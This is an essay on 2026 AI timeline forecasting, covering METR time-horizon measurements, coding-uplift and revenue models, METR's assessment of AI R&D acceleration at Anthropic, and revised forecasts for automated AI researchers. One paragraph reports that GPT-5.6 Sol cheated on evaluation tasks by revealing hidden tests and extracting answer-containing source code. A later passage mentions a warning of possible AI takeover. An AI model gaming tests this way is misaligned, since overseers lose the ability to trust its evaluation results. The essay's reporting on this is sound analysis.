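A test can't measure a model's ability precisely if the model passes almost everything on it. When METR measured Mythos Preview, it called the result "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30.

Because there are so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis change the estimated horizon. METR (2026) examined many of these choices in March. Using only its private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. The estimates of task length are also noisy, so the longest are probably too high, and correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon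 by 25–40%.

The fitted curve can also give a model a lower score when the model improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Most of the alternatives METR tried gave results within the published intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

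GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In some tasks it put code in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, but it did not consider any of the three figures in the table robust. METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on OpenAI's other test scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't use a judgment based partly on the trend as new evidence for it.

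METR kept measuring horizons, although Kokotajlo had worried in December that it would have basically given up by 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives results from an updated suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year.

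The update also covered work that is hard to score automatically, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From a trend to a date

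To get an AC date from these measurements, a forecaster has to assume that METR's tasks represent the work of AI companies, that the trend will continue, and that some particular horizon corresponds to an AC. Critics have attacked all three assumptions, and METR shares many of their doubts.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria a computer can check, whereas most real work depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. METR found that AI performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. *How to game the METR plot* adds that many tasks come from cybersecurity competitions and machine-learning engineering, which companies deliberately train for. METR's January note on the measure's limits concedes much of this. Anything a computer can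 grade can also serve as training material, so it is hard to build a test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance.

The best reply is that forecasts depend more on the horizon's growth rate than on its level. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different levels. If the horizon on real work were ten times shorter than on METR's tasks and doubled every four months, it would lag by about 13 months, which matters but doesn't overturn the forecast. This reply only works if the gap stays constant. If AI improves fastest on tasks that companies can grade, the gap will widen, and the November results on judgment give some reason to expect that. In April, MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR helped develop, showed AI agents completing coding tasks that would take people weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line codebase. That doesn't settle the matter, because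 a program that already exists is an unusually clear specification.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Like Kokotajlo in December, it attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, and it predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. But tenfold annual growth is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as in the November update, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

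In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, but this possible bias remained untested.

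Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem, which is that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, so some of the measured growth in those years probably took relatively little improvement in ability. This can't explain all the growth, because the horizon then rose from one hour to over five in about nine months, doubling roughly every 3.7 months.

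Forecasters disagree most about whether growth in time horizons will become faster than exponential. METR compared several curves on data from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to the newer data and finds that they explain the past about equally well. The exponential reaches a one-month horizon around September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. An accelerating curve reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. A curve that levels off almost never reaches one month.

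A METR researcher replied that an exponential or a slightly faster curve would probably fit the full data since 2019 best. The reanalysis's author then added the older results and still found little difference in fit between the curves, so anyone who prefers one has to argue from theory. The choice of curve matters a great deal for the AI Futures Model. METR noted in January that one parameter, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the model's AC date anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

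It's also unclear what horizon an AC would have. Kokotajlo asked in December whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. If growth is exponential with a four-month doubling time, the gap between those is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years. The meaning of a very long horizon is unclear too, because people do three-year projects with colleagues and managers, and METR has no tasks that involve working with a person over many exchanges. By August the AI Futures Project doubted that any finite horizon necessarily corresponded to an AC.

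### The April update

In April, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also came forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the changes. They switched to Time Horizon 1.1 and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time he used from 5.5 months to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 months to 4.5 months. They also cited Claude Code's annualized revenue, which had reached more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

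Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change brings his forecast forward by about six months. It may well be right, but it is a judgment about what coding automation requires and can't be checked against METR's data.

A simple extrapolation of the recent trend gives a later date than Kokotajlo's mid-2028. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours, a working year, takes almost 11 doublings. At four months per doubling from February 2026, that would happen in September 2029. Kokotajlo's date therefore requires growth to accelerate, through AI's help with research or because longer horizons become easier to reach.

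### Coding uplift and revenue as alternatives

By August the AI Futures Project thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for its forecast, and it added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives. It gave uplift the most weight because it found it easier to estimate how much uplift an automated coder (AC) would provide than how long its time horizon would be, and because it expected growth in uplift to be closer to exponential.

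The simple version of the uplift model assumes that uplift minus one, the gain from using AI, doubles at a constant rate. With *U* for uplift today, *A* for uplift at the AC and *d* for the doubling time, the wait is

*d* · log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives around May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

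| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (full model's median) | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The low starting values come from METR's second trial with open-source developers, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI on more than 800 tasks chosen by 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (an uplift of about 1.2), and the newcomers took 4% less (about 1.04). Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

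METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger effects among the remaining tasks. On tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, the speed-up was 12%, and for the developer who gained most it was 25%. Neither is close to a doubling, but these were open-source programmers using the tools of late 2025, and the keenest AI users were missing. The last two dates in the table are probably several months too late because they treat the old measurements as if they described August 2026.

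Staff at Anthropic gave much higher numbers. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code there reported a median uplift of 1.25. By April 2026, staff reported a geometric mean of 4 with Mythos Preview. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was above the long-run trend on the AECI, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to researchers who felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

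The growth rate could still be accurate if staff exaggerated consistently, but the two surveys used different groups and different averages. The early figure is also so close to 1 that a small error in it would noticeably change the growth rate. If the true uplift in September had been 1.5, there would have been 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6.

Records of code output offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic production function to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and got no help with anything else, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely changes however easily coding and other research substitute for each other. Kwa settled on about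 2.5, though others at METR disagreed. AI may write longer code to do the same thing, and a rough correction for that lowers the estimate to around 2.

Kwa's number covers all of a researcher's work, while Kokotajlo's covers only coding. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, coding is eight times faster, or 4.4 times after the correction for length. Entering 4.4 into the uplift model gives an AC around August 2027. But much of the extra code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. In May METR distinguished between uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value, and showed that the three can differ substantially. An uplift of 20 at the AC is hard to interpret unless the starting figure uses the same measure.

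Anthropic itself was more cautious in its April report on Mythos Preview, which put the acceleration in the overall pace of its AI progress "well short of" a doubling. Both estimates can be right, because progress also depends on compute. Using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculated that a 2.8-fold uplift for researchers would speed up progress about 1.8-fold.

The revenue method fits the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its models' ECI scores. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in ECI. The forecasters guessed how much a company would earn when it first built an AC. For their median estimates, they assumed that revenue growth would slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

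All three methods gave similar AC dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift estimates. A reader raised the more basic objection that speeding up human coders, by any amount, doesn't prove that AI can work without them. The full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and the simple one treats a chosen level of uplift as an AC without addressing the question.

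The August medians were only slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo adopted the model's AC date and moved it one month earlier because of AI 2027's score. Brendan Halstead, who was forecasting with the model for the first time, thought its results were too confident. He lowered the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The team also slowed takeoff somewhat by simulating the time a company needs to train new models before it can benefit from better algorithms.

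From August, the forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. The project's earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Anyone who expects regulation to delay AI would therefore expect an AC later than the August dates. Part of the shift since April may also come from this change in assumption.

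## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and the dispute over it

AI progress had already sped up once before 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The ECI, Epoch AI's single score for general capability, began rising about twice as fast during 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and forecasters began to argue about whether a second speed-up had started.

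### The argument in spring

On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress made in two months. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations. The result might be a fluke. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring later progress forward without making it faster. (Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is much larger.) AI might have learned general planning skills that carry over to ever longer tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

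Todd thought the first two were the most plausible, mainly because the fourth didn't make sense. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that researchers' productivity had risen about 1.6-fold, not the fourfold that Anthropic's staff reported. Because research also needs compute, a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

Revenue seemed to support the opposite conclusion. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But the total can speed up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's growth does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. The price of renting AI chips, which usually falls about 30%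 a year, had risen 30% in four months. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell.

Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, seemed to support the one-off explanation. It came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored about one point above the old AECI trend, compared with almost six for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was a smaller model, and it came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development. Anthropic said that people, not AI, had made the advances behind Mythos Preview.

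### What METR measured

METR published better evidence on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August to October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, data on training compute and staffing, and test results for released and unreleased models.

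The main public result is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. The rate rose from roughly 15 points a year to 29. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7. The unreleased models matter to this result because, as Mowshowitz also notes, someone looking only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos Preview and no change in speed otherwise.

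Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks put the figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. This judgment covers only well-defined tasks, mostly with clear answers. AP (2026) did not mention that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

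Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's but sounded lower in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

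The factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The test is whether capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and whether AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

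### Whether AI is the cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess, so they have to rely on the judgment of a few people who saw the data and were themselves quite unsure. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where redactions affected its findings, and it was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

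The public data are compatible with other explanations. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointed out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also doubled. Each company's slope has therefore doubled once, and the frontier as a whole isn't moving four times as fast as it did at first. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because agents were still poor in 2024. Anthropic's might be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later. This would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers.

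dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. A one-time jump at Mythos Preview doesn't fit the data by itself, because later models kept improving quickly. But a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. That would mean a real acceleration, only a smaller one than 1.9. dprkay's own guess was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as a major factor, and one favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic had redacted.

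Growth in compute for experiments could also explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that it left open how much the compute for testing ideas had grown. Using Greenblatt's model, he calculates that doubling this compute from its usual level would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, more than the 20% METR leaves for all non-AI causes. The doubling is hypothetical, but a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. If AI made them more productive, it would be an indirect cause of the extra compute, so the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle.

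### How much faster researchers would have to be

The day after the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI is doubling the speed of progress, it must be speeding up researchers about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

First, effective compute depends on both training compute and algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. If training compute stays on trend, doubling the growth rate of effective compute requires algorithms to improve 2 + *c*/*s* times as fast as before, where *c* and *s* are the yearly logarithmic growth from compute and from algorithms. That is 3 times as fast if the two contribute equally, and 2.5 times if algorithms contribute twice as much. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up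 and AI's share of it.

Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labor and experiment compute matter equally, using a standard production function in which output is the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays on trend, labor must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a 2- to 3-fold speed-up requires a 4- to 9-fold rise in labor.

Third, new ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimated that after several months of this, the required uplift would be about 10, though she stressed that it could be substantially more or less. She pictured this uplift as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company, which would speed up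 research much more than having ten times as many researchers.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, a twofold speed-up requires an uplift of 9 before the third step, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires about 6, and the 1.4-fold speed-up from the analysis of all developers requires only about 3. Cotra's argument also treats a faster rise in the AECI as faster growth in effective compute, but it's unclear how closely the two correspond.

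In July, Kwa had put the gain at only about 2.5-fold, based on the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. He argued that the gain probably exceeded twofold but was still far below tenfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of the eightfold figure, calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Part of the gap is due to timing. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so by October it was probably higher. If it had doubled again, to 16 times the old level, Kwa's simplest formula, which treats coding as half of a researcher's work, would give an uplift of √16, or 4. To reach 10, the other half of the work would also have to go more than six times faster. That half includes choosing experiments and interpreting results, where Anthropic said in April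 that AI had helped much less.

The most direct support for Cotra's number is weak. Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold uplift in October, but they did so by answering informal Slack polls with emoji. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about risk. In METR's own survey (2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between keeping the AI and having everyone work four times as fast without it. In April, Greenblatt thought even a fourfold increase was very unlikely.

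Tadepalli applied a similar test to a sevenfold uplift, the figure he had used in an earlier, more favorable review of METR's findings. If the uplift were that large, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than lose its best AI models. He doubted that its researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its staff nearly this question, and Tadepalli interpreted the median answer to mean that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its people, to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He converted that into an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

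The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cotra. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers measure only the gain since late 2025, and they come from a different company. But METR's acceleration also dates from late 2025, so 1.3 is still lower than one would expect if AI caused most of that acceleration.

OpenAI's figures on completed tasks also suggest a speedup well short of tenfold. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a researcher's whole workload consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and the 46% that agents completed took no time, the work would go about 1.9 times faster. AI also helps with tasks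 it can't finish alone, so the real gain could be larger, but the slowest parts of the job limit it.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

On November 10 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts much more than it had in August. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, five months earlier than AI 2027 had predicted. (Taking 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration gives about the same number.) Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

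All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters give TED-AI, which would match top experts at virtually all cognitive work, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. As in August, the forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

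They used several methods:

| Method | Main evidence | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | METR's estimate of the current pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labor uplift | Staff self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Anthropic's internal data | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in uplift per ECI point | Staff self-reports and ECI scores | December 2027 |
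| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year ago | ECI scores and the recent speed-up | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These seven results are not all independent. The first and last both depend on METR's estimate, and two others depend on what staff say about their own productivity. The automation data come from Anthropic as well, so nearly all the evidence concerns one company. Benjamin Todd also projected near-full automation by the end of 2027, but he used the same Anthropic chart.

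The February 2027 date is the least robust. To get it, the forecasters ran their existing model and kept only the runs that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. These runs were very unlikely under the model, so they have unusual settings, and many speed up sharply soon afterward. Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May, moved the date later. The filter also uses METR's central estimate without accounting for its uncertainty. At the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration with 80% due to AI means an AI speed-up of only about 1.2-fold, which would have surprised hardly anyone.

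The forecasters know that the model failed. They looked for the cause in its settings and structure but reached no strong conclusions. Until they find the fault, the simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028, are probably more trustworthy than the filtered model. The mid-2028 estimate doesn't account for automation speeding up further progress, but it also relies on self-reports that may be too high.

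### Doubts about 2027

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. He also thought many forecasters were reacting late to what the companies had been saying for months. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Forecasters who had already believed the companies had less reason to change their minds in November.

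Others changed their forecasts substantially. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. These forecasts can't be compared directly with those for an SAR because they refer to different events, and Christiano is warning of a takeover as a possibility.

Tadepalli also points out that METR's report is no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI, because METR studied how fast AI is improving at well-defined tasks inside an AI company. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated, but expect progress elsewhere to depend on data that AI companies can't easily collect. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. His point matters much more for the TED-AI forecast than for the SAR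 one.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also distinguish between kinds of tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work, and they expect human and organizational change to determine the speed of AI's effects. If they are right, the AECI could keep rising at its new rate while the harder parts of research delay an SAR.

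Google DeepMind's recovery is modest evidence against a decisive feedback loop in 2026. Tadepalli had dismissed the company as a contender because he assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to pull ahead. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models then caught up on public benchmarks, although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI help were already the main driver of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. The evidence is only modest because Google DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models and has other advantages, such as its own chips.
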